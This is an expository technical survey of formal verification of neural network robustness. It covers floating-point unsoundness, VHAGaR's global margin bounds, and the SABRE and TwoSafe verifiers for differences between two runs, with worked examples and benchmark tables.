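Even a completed proof may not apply to the network people run, because verifiers analyse a version that uses real numbers. Computers use *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows how much the two versions can differ.

Their simplest example is the sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. In double precision, the 64-bit format, the next number after 2^53 is 2^53 + 2, so adding 1 to 2^53 gives 2^53 again and the whole sum is 0. Subtracting 2^53 before adding 1 gives 1 instead. The same thing happens at 2^24 in single precision, the 32-bit format, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in single precision but 1 in double.

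Szász and colleagues used such sums to build neurons that detect how a computer does its arithmetic. They added these neurons to a digit classifier, where the neurons could trigger a hidden change in its answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another reacted to the order of additions, which depends on the hardware and software. With the same software on a GPU, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

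Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test digits. All eight detected the easiest of the hidden changes, but none detected the change triggered by precision or the hardest of those triggered by the order of additions. None of the computing environments they tried activated this last change, although a different order of additions would. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would still analyse the real-number network. If the deployed network always adds in the same order, a verifier can follow that order and its rounding rules. If the order varies, bounds computed for one order may not cover the others. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard in general.

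An attacker has to build these networks deliberately, but rounding also affects ordinary ones. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples in the 2025 competition that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Some tools also have plain errors. One benchmark has 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof is false. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, while two other tools reported 12 and 18 false proofs. The organisers can check counterexamples but not yet proofs, and they hope to require checkable proofs in the long run.

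A local certificate usually still holds despite rounding errors if the verifier has proved a margin much larger than those errors. A global property without exemptions also covers inputs with margins close to zero, where a tiny error can change the class. For example, suppose a classifier labels a 2-by-2 image "bright" if its four brightness values add up to more than 0.6, and "dark" otherwise. In exact arithmetic, it is invariant to half-turns. But in double precision, adding the values of the image (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0) from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding those of its half-turned copy (0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) gives 0.6, so the computer labels the first image "bright" and the second "dark". A margin threshold can exempt such cases, but only if it is larger than the rounding error on the machine that runs the network.

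## VHAGaR: checking rotation and translation over every possible image

Given a network, a class and a transformation, VHAGaR looks for the smallest margin above which no image of that class changes class when transformed. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call this value the *minimal globally robust bound*. The image is an unknown in this search, so the result applies to every input the network could receive, including noise.

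The two-input network from the first section is small enough to work out by hand. The transformation is the left-right flip, which swaps x1 and x2. Class A scores x1 + max(x1, x2) and class B always scores 1.5.

For class B, the worst images have x1 = 0 and x2 just above 0.75. Their margin is just under 0.75, but their mirror images score just above 1.5 and belong to A. Every B image with a margin above 0.75 keeps its class. The largest possible margin for B is 1.5, for the all-black image, so the bound is 50% of the maximum.

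For class A, the image (1, 0.2) scores 2, the highest possible score, which gives the largest possible margin, 0.5. Its mirror image (0.2, 1) scores 1.2 and belongs to B. The bound for A is therefore 100% of the maximum margin, and the guarantee covers no images in A.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report their bounds as percentages of this kind, which makes networks with different score scales easier to compare.

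### From every image to one image

The definition sets a condition on every image, but a mixed-integer solver cannot handle a constraint over infinitely many images. It can search for a single image, so VHAGaR looks for the largest margin that an image can have and still change class. No image with a larger margin changes class. The smallest margin that rules out a change exceeds this maximum by only the smallest step that the computer's numbers can represent.

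For a class c and a different target class t, the program is:

maximise δ, subject to

- s_c(x) − s_i(x) ≥ δ for every class i other than c
- s_t(x′) − s_i(x′) > 0 for every class i other than t
- x′ = T(x), with every pixel of x between 0 and 1

Here s_i is the score of class i, x is the unknown image and x′ is its transformed version. The first line requires x to have a margin of at least δ, and the second requires the network to assign x′ to the target class. The program also contains two copies of the network, one for x and one for x′. Each unstable ReLU has a yes/no variable, as in Tjeng and colleagues' encoding. VHAGaR solves one program for each target class, in parallel, and the largest result is the bound against any change of class.

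The line x′ = T(x) requires x′ to be the transformed version of x. For a shift of one pixel to the right, it sets each pixel of x′ equal to the pixel one place to the left in x, and makes the first column black. If the user allows a range of shifts, the size of the shift becomes another whole-number unknown. For a rotation, the line contains fixed pixel weights for a single angle, because VHAGaR does not support a range of angles.

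The solver, a commercial program called Gurobi, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the answer. The margin of any image it finds that changes class is a lower bound, and it reduces the upper bound as it rules out larger margins. The user can stop the solver at any time, and the true value lies between the two bounds. Only the upper bound guarantees that images keep their class. If the solver stops with bounds of 20 and 25, every image with a margin above 25 provably keeps its class, and at least one image with a margin of 20 does not.

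### Linking neurons in the two copies

Two copies of a network with 550 neurons need up to 1,100 yes/no variables. VHAGaR reduces the search by working out in advance how neurons in one copy relate to neurons in the other.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate this with a 4-by-4 image in which the perturbation blackens the top-left pixel. Each of the four neurons in the first layer receives one quarter of the image. Three of them receive the same pixels in both copies, so each has the same value in both and needs only one yes/no variable for the pair. The fourth gives the blackened pixel a positive weight, so its value cannot rise. In the next layer, a neuron that gives this one a positive weight cannot rise either, and a neuron that gives it a negative weight cannot fall. The solver can then skip any case that contradicts these relations.

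For a shift, the matching neurons are neighbours. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position. Take one row of pixels p1, p2, p3 and so on, and suppose that neuron k computes

ReLU(w1·p_k + w2·p_(k+1)).

After the row moves one pixel to the right, p_k is at position k + 1 and p_(k+1) is at position k + 2. Neuron k + 1 in the second copy therefore computes the same value as neuron k in the first, and the two can share a yes/no variable. The match fails at the edge, where black pixels enter the image. It also requires the input windows of neighbouring neurons to be one pixel apart, which is true of only one of the convolutional networks in the experiments. In the others the windows are three pixels apart, so a window shifted by one pixel doesn't line up with any neuron's window.

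Where the transformation implies no relation between two neurons, VHAGaR compares the ranges of their values. If the lowest value of one is above the highest value of the other, their order is certain. If the ranges overlap, VHAGaR may solve two small optimisation problems to find the smallest and largest difference between the two values, stopping once the sign is certain. It does this only for a neuron and its counterpart at the same position, because trying every pair would take too long. Missing a relation slows the search but does not affect the correctness of the result.

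### Attacking an unknown image

An ordinary adversarial attack searches for a perturbation that changes the class of a given image. VHAGaR has no given image, so its attack changes the images too. It starts from 10,000 images, chosen from a dataset and an equal number of random noise images to give a wide range of margins. A gradient-based search then adjusts all 10,000 at once, trying to increase each image's margin while moving its transformed version into the target class.

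In a small example, six images start with margins of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and all end at 2, the true maximum. The images that start closest to 2 reach it first. The maximum isn't known in advance, so a wide spread of starting margins makes it more likely that some images start near it.

The highest margin among the successful images becomes the solver's first lower bound, and the solver can discard any part of the search that cannot exceed it. The solver also uses these images for hints about where to start. It initially sets a neuron's yes/no variable to 1 if the neuron is active in more than 95% of them, and to 0 if it is inactive in more than 95%. A bad hint can slow the search but cannot make a bound false.

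Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measured how much each part contributed on two digit classifiers. VHAGaR was 78.6 times as fast as the two-copy program alone, but only 1.7 times as fast as a version with the neuron relations and no attack, so most of the speedup came from the relations. For a 3-by-3 black square near the centre of the image, VHAGaR finished in 0.9 minutes, while the two-copy program alone still had bounds of 4% and 24% after three hours.

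The difference was much smaller for translation. With a shift of three pixels in each direction, VHAGaR took about 6 seconds and the plain program about 30.

### Results for rotation and translation

The experiments used small classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing. The networks had between 20 and 2,077 neurons. Each pair of original and target classes had a three-hour limit on a server with two 64-core processors and eight GPUs.

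Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested rotation and translation on three convolutional networks, none of them for CIFAR-10. The table gives the lower and upper bounds as percentages of the largest possible margin, averaged over pairs of classes. A single number means the rounded bounds are equal. The last row gives, on the same scale, the largest margin of any image in the dataset.

| Transformation | MNIST, 550 neurons | MNIST, 2,077 neurons | Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons |
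|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 1° | 71–74 | 59–61 | 80–81 |
| Rotation by 5° | 77–80 | 61–62 | 85–86 |
| Rotation by 10° | 80–81 | 79 | 89 |
| Vertical shift of 1 to 3 pixels | 90–92 | 87 | 91–92 |
| Horizontal shift of 1 to 3 pixels | 90 | 90–91 | 89 |
| Shift of 1 to 3 pixels in both directions | 93 | 99 | 92–94 |
| Largest margin in the dataset | 30 | 42 | 46 |

These checks took an average of at most 3.8 minutes per pair of classes on the MNIST networks and 16.3 minutes on the Fashion-MNIST network. When every pixel could instead change independently by up to 0.05, the smaller MNIST network still had average bounds of 23% and 44% at the three-hour limit.

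One reason for the difference is that a fixed rotation adds no unknowns. The high bounds probably help too, because no margin can exceed 100%. Once the attack has found an image at 90%, the solver has only a narrow range left to search. For the shift of three pixels in each direction, the attack reached 90% in less than a second, and the final value was 93%.

### Why the guarantee misses real images

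A bound of 80% guarantees that an image keeps its class if its margin is more than 80% of the largest possible margin. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do not report what share of test images exceeds each bound. For rotation and translation, however, the last row of the table shows that every average bound is well above the largest margin in the dataset, so for a typical pair of classes the guarantee covers none of its images. Some pairs may have bounds low enough to cover a few images, but to guarantee that an image won't change to any other class, its margin must exceed the highest of its nine bounds.

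Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call these results counterintuitive, because people can hardly see such small rotations and shifts. For shifts, the likely explanation is that the unknown image doesn't have to resemble a digit. If an image consists of alternating black and white columns one pixel wide, a horizontal shift of one pixel swaps the two colors everywhere. The same shift changes only the edges of a handwritten digit, because its strokes are several pixels wide.

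This explanation is weaker for a one-degree rotation, which moves a pixel 14 places from the centre by only a quarter of a pixel. The formula printed in the paper suggests another explanation. A rotation by 0 degrees should leave the image unchanged, but the formula takes the brightness for row i and column j from row j and column i, which mirrors the image across its diagonal. At every other angle, the formula also produces a mirror image, turned by that angle.

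If the software follows the printed formula, the rotation results are for a much larger change to the image than the labelled angle. On the smaller MNIST network, the bounds are above 70% at one degree and rise by less than ten percentage points between one and ten degrees. We would expect this pattern if mirroring caused most of the change, but it doesn't prove it. The method would work equally well with a corrected formula, because that is also a fixed weighted sum of pixels.

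VHAGaR's bounds are more useful for some other perturbations. Blackening a 5-by-5 square in the corner of the image gave a bound of 2% on the larger MNIST network, where the margins of real digits reach 42%. The upper bound averaged 0.9 times the largest margin in the dataset over all experiments, and 0.69 times excluding rotation and translation.

The bounds also show which mistakes are possible. On the smaller MNIST network, with a 5-by-5 black square near the centre, no image classified as a 5 with a margin above 2 could become a 4. To rule out a change from 5 to 0, the margin had to be above 13. These margins are raw score differences, and the largest on this network is about 39. In another experiment, VHAGaR changed one 4-by-4 square of pixels at a time in images classified as 0. Squares at the centre, where the digit usually is, were the most vulnerable, but changes in the background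 could also alter the class.

A digit whose margin is below the bound may still keep its class at every angle. The bound shows only that some image with about that margin changes class, and that image may be noise. Proving that a particular digit keeps its class requires a local certificate, such as one from Super-DeepG.

### Comparison with Marabou and with sampling

Marabou normally gives a yes/no answer for one threshold at a time, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen extended it with a binary search for the smallest threshold that works. Within the three-hour limit, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was 130.6 times as fast.

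The gap is large mainly because Marabou rarely reached a useful upper bound. For a ten-degree rotation, its upper bound was 155% of the largest possible margin on the smaller MNIST network and 595% on the larger one. A threshold above 100% exempts every image. Marabou's lower bounds were sometimes much better. On Fashion-MNIST, its lower bound for the ten-degree rotation was 82%, compared with VHAGaR's 89%. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen could not test an earlier global verifier that also uses mixed-integer programming, because its code was not available.

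Sampling can produce only a lower bound. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built two sampling methods. The first checks 70,000 images from a dataset and reports the highest margin at which any of them changes class. The second checks 70,000 random images and reports an average.

One experiment compared all the methods on a digit classifier, with a black 3-by-3 square placed at the centre of the image. Each method had to find the margin above which the square could not change any image's classification from 2 to 3. VHAGaR found the exact value within three hours. The two-copy program without VHAGaR's other techniques left a gap of 10.1, and Marabou left a gap of 86.6. Both sampling methods returned values about a third of the true one.

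Across all experiments, VHAGaR's lower bounds were on average 9.2 times as high as those from dataset sampling and 25.6 times as high as those from random sampling. The 25.6 ratio exaggerates how much random sampling misses, because it compares a maximum with an average. VHAGaR took on average 115.9 times as long as the sampling methods.

For the ten-degree rotation on the smaller MNIST network, dataset sampling gave 11% and VHAGaR's lower bound was 80%. Sampling could not have reached 80%, because no image in the dataset has a margin above 30%. VHAGaR's bound therefore comes from images with far higher margins than any in the dataset. A developer who expects only ordinary digits may find the 11% more informative, but it is not a guarantee for digits outside the sample.

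In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm et al. (2025) check local robustness on a sample and derive a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. The required sample size does not depend on the number of pixels, so the method can handle much larger networks than formal verifiers can.

### Margin bounds without rotation

Later work has not extended VHAGaR to a range of angles. The research group's publthe list, Technion's *Publications*, contains no later title on rotation or translation over all images. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, from the same group in 2025, verifies local robustness for groups of inputs. The 2026 verifier by Fukuda and colleagues compares nearby inputs rather than rotated copies.

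Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, who also developed VHAGaR, have instead applied the same kind of bound to pairs of networks that receive the same image. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (2025) studies *quantised* networks, which use low-precision numbers to save computation. Its tool, CoMPAQt, computes the largest margin at which a quantised network can disagree with the original. If the quantised network's margin for an image is above this bound, its answer is certain to match the original's. Otherwise the system tries a more precise version, and if necessary the original.

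In this study, 15% of test images exceeded the bound for a convolutional digit classifier with 8-bit numbers, 94.9% with 12-bit numbers and 99.6% with 16-bit numbers. Over all the networks tested, the combined system reduced the resources needed for multiplication by a factor of 3.8 on average and matched the original network on every possible input.

*Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses a margin bound to protect training data. An attacker may be able to infer that a person's record was in the training set if removing it would change the network's answers. The paper's tool, LUCID, compares a network with all the networks that the same training would produce with any one record left out. When the network's margin on an input is above the bound, all of these networks give the same class, so the system can return it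 unchanged. Otherwise, the system chooses the class partly at random.

At the strictest privacy setting, this reduced accuracy by 1.4% on average. Two established methods that add noise during training reduced it by 12.7%, although their guarantee is broader because it applies to any training set.

Bounds of this kind can be low because the networks being compared have similar decision boundaries and disagree only on images near them. Rotation and translation can change a noise image so much that even a very high margin does not guarantee the same classification. A quantised system can also always fall back on the original network when the margin is too low. There is no equivalent fallback for a rotated image with a low margin, so the system would have to seek a local certificate, abstain or accept the risk.

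## SABRE and TwoSafe: bounding the difference between two runs

VHAGaR determines which of two matching neurons has the larger value, but not how far apart the two values can be. Some other global verifiers bound that distance by computing bounds on the difference between the two runs at each layer, alongside the usual bounds on each run. So far, their developers have used them for pairs of inputs that differ slightly in each coordinate, not for rotated images.

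### From 3 to 0.4 on the two-input network

Suppose two inputs to the network from the first section differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. The hidden neurons compute z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the output is y = z1 + z2. For inputs in the unit square, interval arithmetic places the output of each run between 0 and 3. Subtracting one of these ranges from the other gives a bound of 3 on the difference between the outputs. That bound is useless, because no two outputs of this network differ by more than 2, however far apart the inputs are.

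The two inputs are close, so Δx1 and Δx2 lie between −0.1 and 0.1, where Δ means a value in the second run minus the same value in the first. The input of z1 changes by Δx1 + Δx2 and the input of z2 by Δx1 − Δx2, so each changes by at most 0.2. A ReLU cannot enlarge a change or reverse its direction. If its input rises by 0.2, its output rises by 0.2 when the neuron is active in both runs, by 0 when it is inactive in both, and by something in between when it is inactive in the first run and active in the second. Δz1 and Δz2 therefore stay between −0.2 and 0.2, and y changes by at most 0.4.

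The true maximum is 0.2. For the input of z1 to rise by the full 0.2, x2 must rise by 0.1, but for the input of z2 to rise by 0.2, x2 must fall by 0.1. Intervals do not capture this conflict, just as they do not in a single run, but the quantities they bound here are already small.

The bound of 0.4 also does not depend on the size of the square. If x1 and x2 ranged from 0 to 1,000, the separate output ranges would be a thousand times as wide, but the bound on the difference would still be 0.4. This makes the idea attractive for global proofs, where the domain is wide and the two inputs are close together.

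### Linking the two copies at every layer

Katz and colleagues proposed checking two copies of a network side by side, connected only at the inputs and outputs. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) also connects the copies at every hidden neuron. Each hidden neuron gets two extra variables, one for the difference between the two copies' values before the ReLU and one for the difference after it.

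A linear program can use these variables only if straight lines bound the relation between them. Let Δs be the difference before the ReLU and Δz the difference after it. If Δs lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

l·(u − Δs)/(u − l) ≤ Δz ≤ u·(Δs − l)/(u − l).

For z2 in the example, l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so Δz2 is at most 0.5·Δs + 0.1. The neuron z1 is stable on the unit square, so its difference is exactly Δx1 + Δx2. Adding the two gives

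Δy ≤ (Δx1 + Δx2) + 0.5·(Δx1 − Δx2) + 0.1 = 1.5·Δx1 + 0.5·Δx2 + 0.1,

which is at most 0.3. The improvement from 0.4 comes from using the same Δx2 in both neurons, so that part of it cancels.

Wang and colleagues work through a similar network with one more ReLU at the output and inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum change in its output is 0.2. A linear relaxation gives a range for this change that is 10.9 times as wide as the true range if the copies are connected only at the ends, and 1.38 times as wide with the extra variables.

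For larger networks, the algorithm works on two or three layers at a time. It computes the range of each neuron's value and the range of its difference between the two runs, then uses both as the starting point for the next few layers. It keeps exact yes/no variables for a limited number of neurons and uses the lines described above for the rest.

Wang and colleagues first tested their algorithm on small networks that predict a car's fuel consumption, with input changes of up to 0.001. With 16 hidden neurons, Reluplex took eight hours to find the exact answer and a mixed-integer program took less than a second. With 64 neurons, neither finished within 24 hours, while their algorithm took 50 seconds. On the four networks small enough for an exact answer, its bounds were between 13% and 40% too high.

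Their largest network was a digit classifier with more than 5,000 hidden neurons. In 3.5 hours, they proved that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 changes one of its scores by at most 1.52. The largest change they found by attacking images from the dataset was 0.52, so the true maximum lies between the two. Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that a later version that uses a graphics processor closed between 9% and 60% of such gaps.

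Wang and colleagues also used such a bound in a safety argument for a simulated car that follows another. A network estimates the distance to the car in front from a camera image, and the controller is provably safe if the estimate is off by at most 0.14. The argument needs a global bound rather than a local certificate because nobody knows in advance which images the camera will record. They proved that pixel changes of up to 2/255 move the estimate by at most 0.0568. The largest error on unaltered images was 0.0730, so the total is 0.1298, which is within the limit. However, the 0.0730 was measured on a dataset, and an unfamiliar image could still produce a larger error. The proof also limits each pixel to its own range, so it does not cover every possible image.

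In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with adversarial changes of up to 2/255, the error never exceeded 0.14. With changes of up to 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

In 2024, Banerjee, Xu and Singh introduced RaVeN, which adds a set of special cases. As Fukuda and colleagues explain, RaVeN first checks what it already knows about the neuron in each run:

- if the neuron is inactive in both runs, the difference after the ReLU is zero;
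- if it is active in both, the ReLU leaves the difference unchanged;
- if it is active in only one, the difference is that run's value, with a plus or minus sign.

RaVeN needs an approximation only when the phase is uncertain. The special cases are most useful on small input regions, where they apply more often because many neurons are stable. RaVeN computes its bounds once, without splitting the problem, so it leaves a true property undecided if those bounds are too loose.

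### SABRE splits on the direction of change

Fukuda and colleagues published SABRE in August 2026 to resolve the cases that RaVeN leaves open. SABRE is a branch-and-bound verifier. It picks a neuron and splits the pairs of network inputs into those for which the neuron's input rises from the first run to the second and those for which it falls, instead of splitting by whether the neuron is active or inactive.

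On the two-input network, one such split of z2 gives the exact answer. If the input of z2 rises, Δz2 is at most Δx1 − Δx2, so Δy is at most (Δx1 + Δx2) + (Δx1 − Δx2) = 2·Δx1, which is at most 0.2. Otherwise, Δz2 is at most 0, so Δy is at most Δx1 + Δx2, which is also at most 0.2. The same reasoning with the signs reversed shows that y cannot fall by more than 0.2.

An ordinary split is less effective here. Before any split, the linear program bounds Δy between −0.3 and 0.3. Splitting z2 into its two phases in the second run lowers only the upper bound, to 0.2, because z2 is still unstable in the first run. The verifier has to split z2 in that run too, which makes four cases, while SABRE needs two.

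SABRE's splits can leave the change in a neuron's output uncertain. If a neuron's input rises by 0.2, its output could rise by anything from 0 to 0.2. The problem may therefore still contain approximations after SABRE has split every neuron, so SABRE is sound but not complete. Ordinary splits, by contrast, eventually give an exact answer.

The order of the splits also matters, so SABRE estimates how much splitting each neuron would tighten the final bound, then splits the neuron with the highest estimate. The estimates use numbers that SABRE has already computed for the linear program.

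Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems. In each, the task was to determine whether one output of a network can change by more than a given amount between two nearby inputs. They ran RaVeN first and applied the splitting methods only to the problems it could not solve, so the last three columns of the table count additional problems. MNIST-F is a fully connected digit classifier, and MNIST-C is a convolutional one. GTSRB is a set of photographs of German traffic signs. For ordinary splitting, the table gives the better of two versions.

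| Network | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by ordinary splitting | Added by SABRE's splits in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 | 44 |
| MNIST-F | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 | 44 |
| MNIST-C | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 | 8 |
| GTSRB | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 204 | – | 116 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, or 39%. On ACAS Xu and MNIST-F, even random splits on the direction of change solved far more problems than carefully chosen ordinary splits, so the type of split accounts for much of the gain. On the traffic signs, random splits on the direction of change did worse than ordinary splits, and SABRE did better only because it chose its splits well.

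On CIFAR-10, ordinary splitting did better, seemingly because of the distance between the two inputs. With pairs up to 1/256 apart, both versions of ordinary splitting added 16 problems and SABRE added 5. With pairs up to 3/256 apart, ordinary splitting added 4 and SABRE added 8. The error that SABRE's splits remove is proportional to the width of the difference range, so there is little to remove when the inputs are almost identical. Fukuda and colleagues also found many more unstable neurons in the CIFAR-10 network than in the other convolutional networks, so each split has only a small effect. They suggest combining the two kinds of split, but have not yet worked out when to switch between them.

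### A "global" property around one image

Except on ACAS Xu, whose input ranges come from the original benchmark, each of these problems covers only part of the input space. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Fukuda and colleagues choose a seed image and let each pixel vary in either direction up to a limit, which ranges from 2/256 to 12/256 depending on the problem. Both inputs must lie in this box and may differ by at most 3/256 per pixel.

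A proof of this kind still covers pairs of unknown inputs, so it establishes more about the box than a comparison with the seed image alone would. But calling a digit classifier "globally robust" in this sense describes its behavior only near one seed image. Even the widest of these boxes fills less than one part in 10^800 of the space of 28-by-28 images.

The small boxes also make the problems easier. SABRE solved 41 more problems than RaVeN when only an eighth of the input dimensions varied, and 24 more when all of them varied.

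### TwoSafe's description of a pair of inputs

TwoSafe, which Athavale and colleagues introduced in June 2026, covers much wider boxes. It describes sets of values as *zonotopes*, in which each coordinate is a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables that each range from −1 to 1. For example, the unit square is x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·p1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·p2.

A linear layer turns such sums into other sums of the same form, without any error. In the two-input network, the inputs of the hidden neurons are

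x1 + x2 = 1 + 0.5·p1 + 0.5·p2 and x1 − x2 = 0.5·p1 − 0.5·p2.

Adding them gives 1 + p1, which lies between 0 and 2. Adding their intervals would give −1 to 3, because that ignores that both expressions contain the same p1 and p2. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier replaces the bent curve with a strip around a straight line and adds a new variable for the position within the strip.

TwoSafe builds on VeryDiff, a tool that compares two networks on the same input, such as a network before and after compression. VeryDiff carries three zonotopes through the layers, one for each network and one for the difference between them. If the two networks are identical, the difference starts at zero and stays there, which proves that they always agree. Subtracting the two networks' zonotopes would not prove this, because each unstable neuron has its own error variable in each copy, and these variables do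 not cancel.

Global robustness is defined over two inputs, and Athavale and colleagues describe several natural ways to encode them that do not work. Suppose an input x can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a second input x′ can differ from x by at most 0.1.

- Using the same variable for both, x = x′ = 0.5 + 0.5·p, with a separate variable for the difference, is unsound. The formulas force the two inputs to be equal, so the proof would ignore every pair it was meant to cover.
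- Using unrelated variables for x and x′ is sound, but their difference then ranges from −1 to 1.
- Setting x′ = x + 0.1·b keeps them close together, but lets x′ range from −0.1 to 1.1. The verifier may then report counterexamples outside the permitted inputs.

TwoSafe's encoding, a *differential halo zonotope*, divides the permitted change between the two inputs:

x = 0.5 + 0.45·p + 0.05·a
x′ = 0.5 + 0.45·p + 0.05·b
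x − x′ = 0.05·a − 0.05·b

The shared variable p sets a point between 0.05 and 0.95, and a and b independently move x and x′ by up to 0.05 from that point. Both inputs therefore stay between 0 and 1 and are never more than 0.1 apart. Every pair that meets these two conditions can be produced this way. For example, p = −1, a = −1 and b = 1 give x = 0 and x′ = 0.1.

The shared variables also make later calculations more accurate. While bounding a ReLU, the tool has to compute expressions such as (x − x′) − 0.5·x. If the difference has its own variable, unrelated to those in x, this expression appears to range from −0.6 to 0.1. The halo encoding gives the exact range, −0.55 to 0.05.

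Each input coordinate needs its own p, a and b, so a network with 561 inputs starts with 1,683 variables. Athavale and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check the proof that the encoding is exact.

### Cutting the domain without losing pairs

If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, TwoSafe divides the problem into two smaller ones. For a local property, a verifier can cut the interval from 0 to 1 at 0.5 and check each half separately. For a global property, this would leave out pairs with one input in each half. The inputs 0.48 and 0.55, for example, are close enough to count as a pair, but a verifier that checked pairs only within each half would never compare them and could miss a decision boundary at exactly 0.5.

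TwoSafe instead splits the range of the shared variable p at 0. Both inputs lie between 0 and 0.55 when p is between −1 and 0, and between 0.45 and 1 when p is between 0 and 1. These two parts overlap by 0.1, the maximum distance allowed between the inputs. The pair 0.48 and 0.55 belongs to the upper part, because some p between 0 and 1 gives a shared point of 0.515, their midpoint, and both inputs are within 0.05 of it. By the same reasoning, every other allowed pair belongs to at least one of the two parts.

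TwoSafe can also cut the range of a or b, which narrows the difference between the inputs. It chooses the variable with the greatest estimated influence on the approximation errors.

### Confidence as a gap between scores

TwoSafe can prove both the symmetric confidence condition, which applies when both predictions are confident, and the asymmetric one, which applies when either is. Confidence involves exponentials, which a linear program cannot handle. But if the confidence of a prediction exceeds τ, its score must lead every other score by more than

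ln(τ / (1 − τ)).

For τ = 0.9 this lead is about 2.2, and for τ = 0.6 it is about 0.4. After passing the zonotopes through the network, TwoSafe takes each pair of different classes j and k and sets up a linear program with three requirements:

- in the first run, class j leads every other class by at least ln(τ / (1 − τ));
- in the second run, class k leads every other class by at least the same amount (for the asymmetric condition, by at least 0);
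- the difference between the scores of the two runs agrees with the difference zonotope.

If no values of the variables meet all three requirements, no pair of inputs can break the condition with these two classes. If TwoSafe rules out every pair of classes, the network has the property. If a solution exists, TwoSafe runs the network on the corresponding inputs to check whether they are a real counterexample. If they are not, it splits the problem.

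At τ = 0.9, a violation of the symmetric condition requires the gap between two scores to change by 4.4, from 2.2 in favour of j to 2.2 in favour of k. If the difference zonotope limits the change to 3, this proves the symmetric condition but not the asymmetric one, which a change of only 2.2 can violate. At τ = 0.6, the required change falls to 0.8 for the symmetric condition and 0.4 for the asymmetric one, so the bounds have to be much tighter.

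With more than two classes, an input can have this lead and still fall below the confidence threshold, so TwoSafe also checks some pairs that the property exempts. These extra checks can stop it from proving a property that holds, but they don't make its proofs wrong.

The verifier that Athavale and colleagues published in 2024 handled confidence less precisely. It placed two full copies of a network in Marabou and approximated the softmax with 35 straight segments and a correction for the number of classes. With n classes, the approximate confidence can be too low by as much as

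(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

plus a small error from the segments. This is zero for two classes but a third for five. To prove robustness above a real confidence of 0.9 in a five-class network, the verifier has to check every input whose approximate confidence exceeds about 0.56. Its original tests used networks of at most 50 neurons, and it had no bound on the difference between the copies.

### Proofs in seconds, proofs in two hours, and timeouts

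Athavale and colleagues compared the two tools on four networks, with a limit of two hours per check. The Law network predicts whether a student will pass the bar exam. LHC sorts particles from collisions at the CERN laboratory, and HAR is the activity-recognition network mentioned earlier. The table shows the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved each condition, with the running time in brackets. The researchers tried no thresholds below 0.6.

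| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2.0 s) |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

The 2024 verifier proved the conditions only for Law, where it took about as long as TwoSafe. On HAR, it ran out of memory every time. On LHC and ACAS Xu, it either timed out or reported counterexamples within seconds. Where TwoSafe had proved the property, Athavale and colleagues inspected these counterexamples by hand and found them spurious.

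Below the thresholds in the table, most of TwoSafe's own checks ended without an answer. On LHC, both conditions timed out at 0.7 and 0.6. On HAR with ε = 0.01, the symmetric check timed out at 0.8 and 0.7, but at 0.6 it found a real counterexample, in which the network confidently assigned different activities to two nearly identical sets of readings. This counterexample also violates the asymmetric condition at 0.6, although the check of that condition ran out of memory.

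The HAR network has the most inputs but was among the quickest to verify, which seems to contradict the argument that wide boxes with many dimensions make global proofs slow. TwoSafe proved every HAR result in the table without splitting the problem, while the symmetric ACAS Xu proofs needed between 2,838 splits at a threshold of 0.99 and 168,798 at 0.6. Depth is one likely reason, since ACAS Xu has six hidden layers and errors in the difference bound grow from layer to layer. The HAR network's training probably also helped, because it penalized large weights, and small weights keep small input differences small. A network of the same size trained without this penalty could be much harder to verify.

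The perturbations were also tiny. HAR's inputs range from −1 to 1, so the two values of ε are 1/2,000 and 1/200 of that range. The larger one would be 0.005 on the 0-to-1 scale of pixel brightness, little more than one of the 256 levels in a stored image. Only Law, which has seven ReLUs, had a proof for changes as large as a twentieth of the input range.

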